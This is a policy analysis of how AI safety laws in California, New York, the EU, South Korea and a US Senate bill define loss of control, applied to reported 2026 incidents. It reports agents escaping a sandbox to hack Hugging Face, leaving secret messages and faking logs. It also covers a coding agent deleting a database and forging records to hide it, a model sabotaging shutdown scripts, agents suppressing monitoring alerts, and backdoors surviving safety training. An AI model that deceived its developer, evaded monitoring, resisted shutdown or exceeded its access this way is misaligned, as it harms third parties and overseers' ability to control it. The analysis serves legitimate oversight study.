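| **Water-plant fault** | Assess: no. Report: only after a death or injury. | Assess: yes. Report: only after serious harm. | Assess: yes. Report: once it harms people's safety or rights. |

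These are readings of the texts, and several of them are close.

The EU Code defines loss of control partly as losing the ability to "reliably direct" a model. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research point out that, read literally, this covers a model that cheats on a test. It would also cover a coding agent that wiped a company's production database in 2025 despite instructions to change nothing. They argue against reading the Code so broadly because none of the concrete scenarios they found in the research literature was this mild, and because the Code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market.

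The point about systemic risk is persuasive, but the point about the literature is weaker. Researchers tend to write scenarios about disasters, and their choice of subject is little evidence of what the Code's drafters meant. Still, a signatory can't ignore the cheating, because the Code lists misalignment with human intent as a source of risk, and an agent that removes the checks from a hobby project might do the same to a hospital's dosing software.

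*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report for the think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, describes experiments in which researchers planted hidden behaviour in models. Safety training failed to remove it, and sometimes taught the models to recognise tests and hide the behaviour better. A developer that has read about these experiments can foresee that some model might have a hidden tendency. It may still be unable to foresee that its own model will sabotage power companies, and SB 53 probably requires something closer to that kind of foresight.

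The Code goes further by requiring open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. But the evaluators would find nothing unless one of them happened to set the test machine's clock to 2029. The law therefore formally covers the case, but whether testing reveals the behaviour depends on the evaluators' skill and luck.

If a chatbot is loyal to its developer but deceives the public, none of the state provisions about control applies, because the chatbot neither evades the developer's control nor deceives the developer. If the developer had told the model to help it release a nerve agent, SB 53's clause on weapons would apply, because that clause applies regardless of whose idea it was.

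In Europe, the developer must assess the risk of harmful manipulation and tell the AI Office which principles it intends its model to follow. But the developer is the wrongdoer here and writes the assessment itself, so it would have to either confess or lie. The main effect of the duty is therefore to make lying a second breach. An outside evaluator might notice the pattern in the chatbot's answers, unless the developer had switched off that behavior for the evaluation.

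**The gradual handover.** Suppose the banks begin by checking every loan, and each year stop checking a fifth of those they still look at. After ten years,

share still checked = 0.8^10 ≈ 11%

and in no single year did anything happen that a newspaper would report. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, distinguish "active" loss of control, in which an AI system undermines its overseers, from "passive" loss, in which people stop overseeing it. The state definitions cover only some active cases, since nobody could call the model's behaviour evasion or theft.

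The Code's definition might cover the banks' case. They can still switch the model off, but it is doubtful that they can *reliably* shut it down if doing so would stop lending across the country. The Code's list of propensities doesn't help, because the model behaves just as it did in the first year and only the banks have changed.

Under California's law, the developer has no duty to assess the risk of the water-plant fault, because a broken network is not evasion or a listed crime. But if the flood injures someone, the developer probably has to report a loss of control. The duty to report is therefore wider than the duty to assess in this case, which is the reverse of what one would expect from a law meant to prevent harm.

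### The case that the definitions miss misalignment

The most obvious criticism of the definitions is that they apply only after harm has occurred, which is largely true of the reporting rules in California and New York. In none of the seven rows does a developer have to report anything to either state before someone has died or been injured. Both states do require developers to report deception that harms no one, but only if it happens outside tests and shows that a catastrophe has become materially more likely.

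Waiting is risky if a problem becomes harder to fix as it grows. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warn in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study from the research organisation RAND, that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues add that AI systems can act faster than people can respond. The severe cases they describe may never happen, but reporting a harmless escape is a very small burden for a developer, so even a modest chance that the warnings are right would justify requiring a report.

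Barrett and colleagues also cite a view that losing control of an AI is a harm in itself because of its psychological effect, even if nothing else follows. A legislature could require the report without accepting this view, as long as it accepted that the next escape might be worse.

A related complaint, that the laws ignore models' tendencies, is fair for California and New York but not for the EU Code. In the two states, the thresholds in a developer's framework concern capabilities, and behaviour matters mainly when it could lead to catastrophe. The EU Code lists tendencies, which it calls propensities, and requires signatories to test for them. Korea's law falls somewhere in between.

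The third complaint is that nobody has defined "control". The lack of a definition in California's SB 53 could matter in court. The Assembly committee that analysed the bill took its category of "malfunctions" from the *International AI Safety Report*, which defines loss of control as AI operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". A developer could argue that SB 53 uses "loss of control" in the same sense. The water-plant fault would then not count, even if a worker had drowned, because the engineers regained control after six hours.

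The Attorney General could answer that a loss of control under SB 53 need not be irreversible, because the law makes it reportable after a single bodily injury, which would be a strange threshold for something irreversible. That seems the better reading, but a one-line definition would have avoided the argument. A court also can't borrow a settled meaning from another industry, because Stix and colleagues found that "loss of control" can mean a leak of personal data in cybersecurity, a skid in the car industry, and a runaway chain reaction in nuclear power.

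### Replies to these complaints

**Harm is easier to prove than a disposition.** Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe an experiment in which an agent learned to play a simple computer game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent reliably reached it. When the researchers moved the coin to the middle, the agent ignored it and kept moving right. Anyone who had watched only the training would have concluded that the agent had learned to seek the coin.

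More capable models may also behave differently during tests. According to the same report, OpenAI and Apollo Research found in 2025 that models misbehaved covertly less often when they were aware of being evaluated. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 early trials. Clearer instructions reduced the sabotage in some models but didn't eliminate it. A statute that limited a model's "tendency to resist shutdown" would therefore need to specify how testers should word their instructions.

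All this is a good reason not to fine a company merely because its model has a bad disposition, but a much weaker reason to ignore what a model has done. When an agent forges a log, there is a dated file and usually a record of who found it, regardless of what one believes about the agent's goals.

**People disagree about whose values count.** The glossary in Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' report describes alignment as steering AI towards "a person's or group's intended goals, preferences, or ethical principles", but doesn't specify which person or group. Under this definition, the loyal chatbot is aligned if the group is its developer and misaligned if the group is its users.

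The objection is strong against a law that penalises misalignment with human values. Officials would have to decide, for example, whether a model that explains assisted dying is misaligned, and a new government might decide differently. The objection is weaker against a law that penalises misalignment with the developer's intent, because the developer can write down what it intends and officials can compare the model's behaviour with that. But a law limited to intent would not cover the loyal chatbot. Ordinary rules on deception or political campaigning would probably deal with it better, because the company is at fault rather than the model.

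Some behaviour can also be identified as misaligned without first deciding which values a model should have. For example, a model that hides its objectives from its developer, its users and the government is a problem for all of them.

**Duties to assess risk can apply before harm occurs.** The definition of catastrophic risk covers harm that has not happened, so a developer that knows about a dangerous tendency in its model may have to assess it before anyone is hurt. This answers much of the complaint that the laws wait for harm. The answer is stronger in Europe, where a signatory must look for such tendencies, than in California, where the developer must first foresee a disaster of a kind the law lists.

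The assessment also depends on unsettled science. Stix and colleagues report that researchers have not agreed which capabilities and propensities could lead to loss of control, or at what level they become dangerous. They suggest that policymakers focus for now on factors outside the model: where a company uses it, what tools it has, and what it is allowed to do with them. Restricting these helps against a hidden tendency, because a model that cannot write to a power company's control software cannot plant a fault there, whatever it learned in training. But the restriction also makes the model less useful to the power company.

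**A law that covered only misalignment would also have gaps.** It would not cover the stolen weights or the water-plant fault. Similarly, Apollo Research notes that "pure malfunctions" could cause a loss of control even if researchers had solved alignment. Barrett and colleagues note that every AI in a system might operate exactly as its training intended and still contribute to an accident. They are right, which is a reason for the law to cover both misalignment and harm.

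### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

The wording that comes closest to defining misalignment is in U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill that the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced on 29 September 2025. It defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as one in which an AI system does any of the following:

- "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming by human designers or operators";
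- breaks rules that those people have set;
- changes its operating rules or safety constraints without permission;
- "operates beyond the scope intended" by them;
- "pursues goals that are different from those intended";
- undermines human oversight or the means of switching it off; or
- "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity".

The bill separately defines "scheming behavior" as "behavior by an AI system to deceive human designers or operators", for example by hiding its capabilities or objectives. Both are kinds of "adverse AI incident", as are a risk that a hostile power will weaponise the system, a threat to critical infrastructure, and a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets. An attempt at any of these also counts. Only the last item on the list above mentions harm, and the bill sets no minimum death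 toll or dollar loss.

The definition of loss of control is very broad. It covers a chatbot that writes 200 words when its user asked for 100, because the chatbot has behaved contrary to its instructions. The problem is worse when designers and operators disagree. Suppose an operator tells an agent to remove the safety checks from an insulin pump's software, and the agent refuses because its designer trained it to. On a literal reading, the refusal is a loss-of-control scenario because the agent disobeyed its operator, but obeying would also have been one because the agent would have broken its designer's rules.

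This matters less than it might because the bill uses the definition in a testing programme. The Department of Energy would test AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations and collect data on how likely each is to have an adverse incident. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data or model weights on request. No one could release a covered system without complying. The fine would be at least $1 million a day, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California.

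But the bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that had cooperated could still release a model that the department found had schemed in half its tests. The bill also contains no general duty to report incidents. An overly broad definition does little harm when it only determines what a government laboratory measures. If the same definition triggered incident reports, an agency would receive more reports of trivial errors than it could handle.

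Assessments under the bill would clearly extend to the cheating agent and the staged deception, since the bill does not exclude behaviour that a test was meant to provoke. They would also cover the hidden tendency, because the programme measures how likely an incident is, not only what has already happened. Government testers could miss the tendency as easily as a company's own testers could, though they would have less reason to stop looking. The stolen weights would count if a hostile power might use them as a weapon, and the water-plant fault would count as a threat to critical infrastructure.

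The loyal chatbot does what its designers intended, so only the clause on civil liberties could apply to it. That clause might also cover the gradual handover, but it requires an "incident", and it lists three kinds of erosion joined by "and", which could mean that all three must occur together. The programme's yearly plan for Congress would be better suited to addressing the handover, because it must evaluate whether AI systems could "exceed human oversight".

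The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee on the day the senators introduced it. Solender (2026) reported on 15 September, in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, that a year later the senators were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote. A bill that has not passed lapses when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so they will probably have to reintroduce it. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won majorities in both houses that November, but that the shape of any AI legislation remains unclear.

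Hawley has since put more weight on harm. At a hearing on 30 September 2026 he called for companies to pay for the damage their agents cause, and he has outlined legislation to make them liable when they design agents recklessly (MeriTalk, *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*). Liability might give a developer a reason to look for the hidden tendency, but nobody could sue over it until it caused damage. At the same hearing Chris Painter, the president of the evaluation organisation METR, asked for more public information about incidents of unwanted agent behaviour, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026). A duty to disclose such incidents could cover the cheating agent, which Hawley's newer plan would not.

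Other bills in Congress use narrower ideas. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the Frontier Act, which would let the commerce secretary restrict a company's AI development if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", and the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to maintain a way to shut down their systems. A working switch would help at the water plant if it didn't depend on the network that had failed.

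### Apollo Research's three degrees

Stix and colleagues respond to the confusion over "loss of control" by distinguishing three degrees. "Deviation" covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. They reserve the term "loss of control" for the last two.

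They arrived at these degrees by reviewing 130 works, in which they found 40 loss-of-control scenarios. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate an economic cost. Eight of the 12 fell in the bounded category and four in the strict one. To compare costs that ranged from $30 billion to $550 trillion, they used a logarithmic scale:

score = 100 × log10(cost in dollars) / log10(5.5 × 10^14)

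Apollo puts the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at $1.4 billion, which scores 62. An agent that locked out its operators and ruined $900 million of equipment would therefore count only as a deviation. The figure is adjusted for inflation from a 2011 American government assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. California's SB 53 has a $1 billion threshold, which scores 61, so a legislature that adopted Apollo's degrees and regulated only the upper two would have almost the same financial threshold.

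The scale also works poorly for an escape that hasn't hurt anyone. The degrees are supposed to depend on both how severe an event is and how hard it is to stop, but Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for both, on the grounds that events that last longer usually cost more. That is reasonable for blackouts and recessions, but not for a model that has copied itself to servers nobody can reach and stays inactive there. Such a model is very hard to stop but has so far cost almost nothing.

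Taken alone, the degrees would add little to the state laws. The water-plant fault would qualify only if it did enormous damage. Stix and colleagues left the gradual disempowerment of humans out of their study because it was too uncertain, which excludes the most worrying versions of the handover. They do warn that loss of control can develop gradually, without people noticing, and they accept that some deviations may be early warnings of something worse.

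The degrees would be more useful if each carried its own duty, as Apollo Research recommends. For example, a developer might have to keep a record of deviations for inspectors and report anything more serious within a day. Including the cheating agent in the record would take little extra work, and an inspector who saw the same cheating in 400 hobby projects could ask what else the agent was working on.

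### Emergency response and warning levels

RAND's study deals with what governments should do when humans begin to lose control of an AI. It defines loss of control as situations where "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. This wording has one clear advantage over California's, which is that it covers oversight that fails because a model evades it, because the network breaks, or because the overseers have stopped paying attention. It could therefore cover the water plant case and perhaps the banks. It would not cover the hobby project, where nothing catastrophic could follow, or the loyal chatbot, whose developer intended the result.

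Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that governments consider mandatory reporting of AI risks as well as potential incidents. A duty to report risks would also cover the staged deception, and the hidden tendency once someone found it. They also want governments to help protect model weights, which would make the theft less likely but would not require anyone to report it.

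The Institute for Security and Technology has proposed something closer to a set of thresholds. Its report borrows a method that intelligence agencies use to anticipate attacks. An "indicator" is a behaviour to watch for, and an "indication" is evidence that it has happened. The seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of a goal that only looked right in training, and gradual drift in a model's behaviour. The report also sets out six levels of warning. The last column of the table applies them to the cases above.

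| Level | Evidence | Nearest case |
|---|---|---|
| **0: Baseline** | No indications anywhere | The hidden tendency, until someone observes it |
| **1: Low** | Indications only in research or controlled tests | The staged deception |
| **2: Medium** | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that point to the same indicator | The cheating agent |
| **3: High** | Consistent patterns across deployments, two or more indicators together, or growing frequency | The cheating agent, if many customers saw it |
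| **4: Severe** | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm | None |
| **5: Emergency** | Control fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective, harm on a large scale | None |

Level 1 is the most useful addition to existing law, because it takes some account of behaviour that has appeared only in tests. The state laws exclude most such behaviour from their incident reports, probably so that companies won't be punished for testing thoroughly. A confidential report with no penalty would preserve most of that protection, and officials would learn about the deception in the staged test before the model did the same thing in real use.

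The levels cover the other cases less fully. The manipulation indicator covers a model that exploits vulnerable users, regardless of who told it to, so it might include the loyal chatbot. None of the indicators fits a theft or a broken network. The report discusses people gradually surrendering control to AI, but none of its indicators measures how dependent they have become. A regulator could measure this by asking the banks each year what share of loans a person still checks.

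The levels would also need tighter drafting before anyone attached duties to them. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues examine the 2025 database deletion that Stix and colleagues class as a deviation. They report that the agent, a coding assistant, also created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide what it had done and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data. They see deception, scheming and a rudimentary form of self-preservation in this. The case therefore combines three indicators with concealment and measurable harm, all of which appear in the description of Level 4. But that description also includes "widespread production incidents", and the report doesn't make clear whether Level 4 requires all of these conditions or only one. If one is enough, this deletion put the world at the second-highest level of alert, rather than being an isolated incident at Level 2.

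## The definitions applied to incidents of 2026

In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers, and a California official told lawmakers that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report it. This section applies the definitions to that incident and three others from 2026, though some of the facts are still secret. No court has applied the definitions to any of the four, so the classifications below are interpretations of the texts, except where an official has taken a position.

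### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had reduced their usual safeguards and put them in a sandbox that was supposed to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got out, compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model did most of this. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 1,200 agents found a message board and used it to coordinate, and that about 700 joined the attack.

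The agents were apparently trying to get a better score on a test. The first explanation from OpenAI, their developer, was that they went looking for the answers. OpenAI wrote that their actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", and according to CyberScoop, a security news site, it concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had.

The known harm was modest. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the agents were active inside Hugging Face for about two and a half days. Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed connected with hacking tests. Nobody reported an injury. In September, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion.

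Three of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident require harm that did not occur here. The agents carried out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, which is on the law's list of catastrophic conduct, but the damage was far less than $1 billion. OpenAI had also lost control of its models in any ordinary sense, since Hugging Face stopped the attack days before OpenAI traced it to its own test. But developers have to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury.

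The remaining definition is deception of the developer, which requires no harm. Escaping a sandbox through a flaw is not obviously deception, since it need not involve telling the developer anything false. Using stolen credentials is closer to deception, but the agents used them against Hugging Face, not the developer. The best evidence of deception comes from three outside investigators, whom OpenAI allowed to work at its offices for six days. Mission Local reports that Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs.

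An agent that fakes a log its developer relies on is deceiving the developer. The remaining doubt is whether the deception serves to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, as the definition requires, since these agents may only have been trying to score higher. But an agent that hides its cheating so that nobody stops it is subverting monitoring in order to score well, so it has both purposes.

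#### Whether the test excuses the report

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That reading seems too broad, because the exclusion covers an evaluation designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking. KQED also points out that OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the test environment or break into another company.

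OpenAI's lawyers could answer that hackers routinely cover their tracks, so a hacking test also invites deception. This would be a good answer if the agents had altered records only on the machines they were supposed to attack, but it is weaker if they altered the records OpenAI used to supervise them.

KQED describes a test of an Anthropic model that fits the exclusion better. A researcher challenged an early version of Mythos to break out of an isolated system and send a message. The model did so, then found a way onto the wider internet, which nobody had asked it to do. If it had deceived Anthropic to break out, the exclusion would probably have covered that deception, but it might not have covered a second one meant only to reach the internet.

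#### Whether the incident showed increased catastrophic risk

The incident must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Several hundred agents attacked a company's working systems for more than two days without their developer stopping them. One can easily imagine the same agents attacking a power company. OpenAI itself called the breach a "warning shot", according to IBTimes UK.

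OpenAI could reply that it already knew its models were good at hacking, so the incident revealed little about the risk. But the discovery that its agents would coordinate and fake their logs seems new enough to satisfy the condition. OpenAI could also point to its safeguards, since its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states in a heading that its production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. This is some reassurance about OpenAI's products, but SB 53 also covers catastrophic risk from a developer's own use of its models, and OpenAI was not using those guardrails in its research environment.

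#### The state's conclusion

On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Mission Local, which quotes him, doesn't report which condition he thought was missing. He spoke 16 days before OpenAI and the investigators published their reports, so the evidence about the faked logs was not yet public. The Office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it doesn't address deception. On the facts now public, OpenAI arguably had to report the hack.

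The deadline would depend on when OpenAI discovered the deception. If it knew by 21 July, when it disclosed its role in the hack, its 15 days ended by 5 August. If it learned of the faked logs only from the later investigation, the period could have run until 10 September, 15 days after the reports came out.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. A company that sees a warning but doesn't understand it has probably not "discovered" an incident, so this wording favours inattentive companies. The outside investigators can't settle the date of discovery, because OpenAI limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July and they agreed not to examine how well it had investigated and responded.

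#### New York, Europe and South Korea

The RAISE Act was not yet in force. If it had been, the same definitions would have applied, so New York would have faced the same argument about deception, but with a 72-hour deadline.

New York's original bill would have made the answer much clearer, because it covered unrequested behaviour that showed an increased risk of critical harm, even in evaluations. Scott Wiener told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would also have covered the incident, and he is probably right because its wording was similar.

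The EU Code requires a developer to submit an initial report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. Using stolen credentials to break into a company's production systems seems serious, even though the agents took little. OpenAI's report was therefore due by 26 July at the latest.

OpenAI's best objection is that Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market. This exemption might cover the research model that did most of the hacking, but it would not obviously cover GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part and was already a released product. OpenAI could add that the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention cybersecurity breaches. The Commission could not yet impose fines in July, but the duty to report already applied.

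In South Korea, the break-in would probably not have been an "AI-related safety accident" under the draft notice. The definition requires an infringement of someone's life, safety or fundamental rights, or serious harm to public safety. Five datasets about hacking tests are unlikely to reveal much about anyone's private life. Hugging Face could claim an infringement of its property, but it is unclear whether a company counts as "someone". The operator would also have to meet the Enforcement Decree's three conditions.

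### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during cybersecurity evaluations dating back to April. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Malicious software from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. There were no reports of injuries.

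Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* describes the Claude models as breaking out of their test environments, but the evaluations were misconfigured, so what happened may have been quite different. If evaluators tell a model to attack a practice target and mistakenly give it access to a real one, the breach could be their error, and the model may be doing exactly what they asked. If the model notices that the target is real and carries on, it is probably acting against their intent, and the breach could be a case of misalignment.

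SB 53 does not require a report in either case. Nobody was hurt, and nothing Anthropic is known to have disclosed suggests that the models deceived the company to get around its controls. Without deception, it makes no difference whether the evaluation was designed to elicit the behaviour. The breaches may well have shown an increased catastrophic risk, since models that can enter three organisations by mistake could presumably enter others on purpose, but SB 53 does not count increased risk alone as an incident.

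The result would have been the same under the amended RAISE Act. New York's original bill would probably have covered the breaches as a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, even if the models had followed their instructions.

Under the EU Code, the model's involvement must have led to the breach, but it doesn't matter whose fault the breach was. Anthropic has signed the Code, so if any of the three breaches was serious, Anthropic had to report it within five days of learning that its model was involved. Counting from the public disclosure, the deadline was 4 August at the latest. Anthropic could raise the research exemption too, at least for its internal model.

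A misconfigured test fits the Korean word for "failure" better than the Hugging Face attack does, because something had gone wrong with the equipment. Whether the test was an accident would depend on what the models reached. Access to personal records could raise a question of privacy, while access to an empty server would harm nobody's rights.

### The Medicare portal

In June an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* probably refers to this event when it accuses OpenAI's agents of attacks on "foreign government databases storing sensitive health information". IBTimes UK mentions Australian government websites among the alleged incidents. The type of database doesn't show what was in the files, which might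 have held patients' records or only drafts of web pages.

Under SB 53, the contents of the files make no difference. Reading a stranger's medical file causes no bodily injury, and a breach of privacy is not on the law's list of harms. The agent may have got past the portal's controls, but the deception item covers only the developer's controls. If the agent also hid what it was doing from OpenAI, the case would be closer to the Hugging Face one. OpenAI would then have to consider whether the agent was in a test designed to produce such deception, and whether opening a few files demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The second would be hard to show. The amended RAISE Act would have led to the same result, and even New York's original bill would have required evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

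Under European rules, opening the files could be a serious cybersecurity breach if they were sensitive. If they were not, the other relevant provision is the Code's 15-day rule, which covers infringements of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. But EU law would not usually protect Australian patients whose records are in an Australian database.

South Korea's AI Basic Act also has a geographic limit, since it applies to conduct abroad only if that conduct affects the Korean market or users in Korea. If an agent opened patients' records on Korea's own health insurance portal, the draft notice would probably treat this as an accident, because the Korean Constitution protects privacy. The agent's operator would have to report it within 24 hours if the system was covered. Of the events discussed here, this is the one where Korea's definition would reach furthest beyond California's.

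### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

In September OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

There was no known victim, and the event was not an incident under SB 53. Nothing in the reported reason involves the model deceiving OpenAI. Even if the model did, the tests may have been designed to see whether it would, and SB 53's exclusion for such tests would then apply. A model that exceeds its authority might well pose a greater catastrophic risk, but OpenAI would have no duty to report that as an incident. The result would be the same under the amended RAISE Act. New York's original bill covered unrequested behaviour even in tests, so it might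 have required a report, but only if OpenAI found evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

Because OpenAI did not release the model, it also did not have to publish a transparency report in California. If it used GPT-6.1 Astra internally and assessed the catastrophic risk, it had to summarize that assessment in its confidential submissions to the Office of Emergency Services. The statute therefore gives the public no way to find out about the tests.

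The Code does not treat a bad test result as a serious incident, and a signatory normally has to provide a Model Report only when it places a model on the market. The Code does forbid a signatory to proceed with a model whose risk is unacceptable, and OpenAI's decision is the kind of restraint that rule is meant to produce. If the tests suggested that an earlier model already on the market had the same tendency, OpenAI might have to update that model's report. South Korea's draft would not count the result as an accident, because no risk had materialised.

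OpenAI looked for a bad tendency, found one and held the model back, so punishing the company would be odd. But other developers could learn from the result, and the case for a confidential report without a penalty is strongest when a company has behaved responsibly.

The table gives the likely result for each event, on the facts that are public.

| Event | SB 53, and the amended RAISE Act if it had been in force | RAISE Act as first passed | EU Code | South Korea's draft notice |
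|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hugging Face** | Arguably reportable as deception; a state official concluded that it was not | Reportable | Reportable within five days, unless the research exemption applies | Probably not an accident |
| **Anthropic's evaluations** | Not reportable | Probably reportable | Reportable within five days if serious, with the same exemption | Depends on what the models reached |
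| **Medicare portal** | Not reportable | Only if it showed increased risk | Possibly, as a serious breach | No, unless it affected Korea |
| **GPT-6.1 Astra** | Not reportable | Only if it showed increased risk | Not reportable as an incident | Not an accident |

### What the authorities are known to have received

Nobody has publicly confirmed a critical safety incident report to California about any of these events. Snow's statement shows that his office did not think OpenAI had to file one about Hugging Face, but OpenAI could have done so voluntarily. KQED reported that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, which the spokesperson did not name. This does not establish that OpenAI filed a report under SB 53.

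A fuller answer is not possible because the public cannot obtain incident reports through records requests. CalMatters (2025) reported before the law took effect that even legislators may receive redacted versions. California's first yearly summary, due from 2027, might help a little. If it showed that the Office had reviewed no incidents in 2026, that would imply either that developers had filed no reports or that the Office had not finished reviewing any. A count of one or two would not identify the companies involved.

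At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". A legislator with oversight of the law therefore knew little more about compliance than the public did.

No filing with the EU's AI Office about the four events appears to be public either. The EU would be particularly interested in an incident in May, when autonomous agents hijacked a German website. Mission Local, citing Reuters, reports that this came to light only in September and that it involved OpenAI. If the breach was serious, OpenAI had five days to report it after learning that its model was involved, but the date it learned this is not publicly known.

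### Investigations outside SB 53

Other authorities have relied on more general powers. Alabama's Attorney General subpoenaed OpenAI in August, according to the office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Alabama also belongs to a group of 15 states that has asked OpenAI for information. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the group as seeking transparency and accountability after a model operated without adequate safeguards.

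The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. A senior official confirmed the investigation on 30 September and said it aimed to uncover potential dangers to consumers, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*. The Commission does not have to show that an event was a critical safety incident. The investigation does not establish that any company broke the law.

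In September, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident. At the end of the month he served OpenAI with a subpoena about a wider set of incidents. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) quotes him as saying that developers must ensure their models do not carry out cyberattacks "either during model testing and development or once models are placed into service". Bonta evidently thinks a developer's general responsibilities are the same in tests as in other settings, although SB 53's deception item distinguishes between the two.

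### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The title page of his complaint cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The state could still rely on SB 53, because the Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful" business practices, which include breaches of other statutes. Bonta's allegations that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards resemble breaches of SB 53's duties.

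One advantage of the general laws is that Bonta does not have to prove mass casualties or fit the events into the definition of deception. A court can also order a company to stop a public nuisance, whereas SB 53 provides for financial penalties. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

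The penalties could be smaller, however. IBTimes UK reports that Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by both,

total penalty = 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

which is less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The total would be much higher if the court counted a violation for every customer whom OpenAI misled.

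Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had "lost control" of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents by the time he sued, at most about a third of the alleged total. The incidents were not necessarily all successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegation.

The complaint uses "loss of control" for events in which nobody was injured, which is closer to ordinary usage than SB 53's reporting rule. California can therefore accuse a company of losing control of its agents 80 times without being entitled to a report of any of those incidents as a loss of control. Bonta appears to have obtained the number through his own investigation, and he complains that OpenAI has refused to give him details of all the incidents it knows about.

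One of Bonta's other allegations may fit SB 53 better than any of the four events. The Associated Press reports that, according to Bonta, OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents it was using internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn off monitoring. An agent that suppresses an alert to hide something from its developer is deceiving the developer to subvert monitoring. The exclusion for evaluations would not apply to ordinary internal use. But "able to" could describe a capability that OpenAI found in a test. If the agents had done this in their normal work, OpenAI would only have to decide whether it demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk, and it would be hard to argue otherwise.

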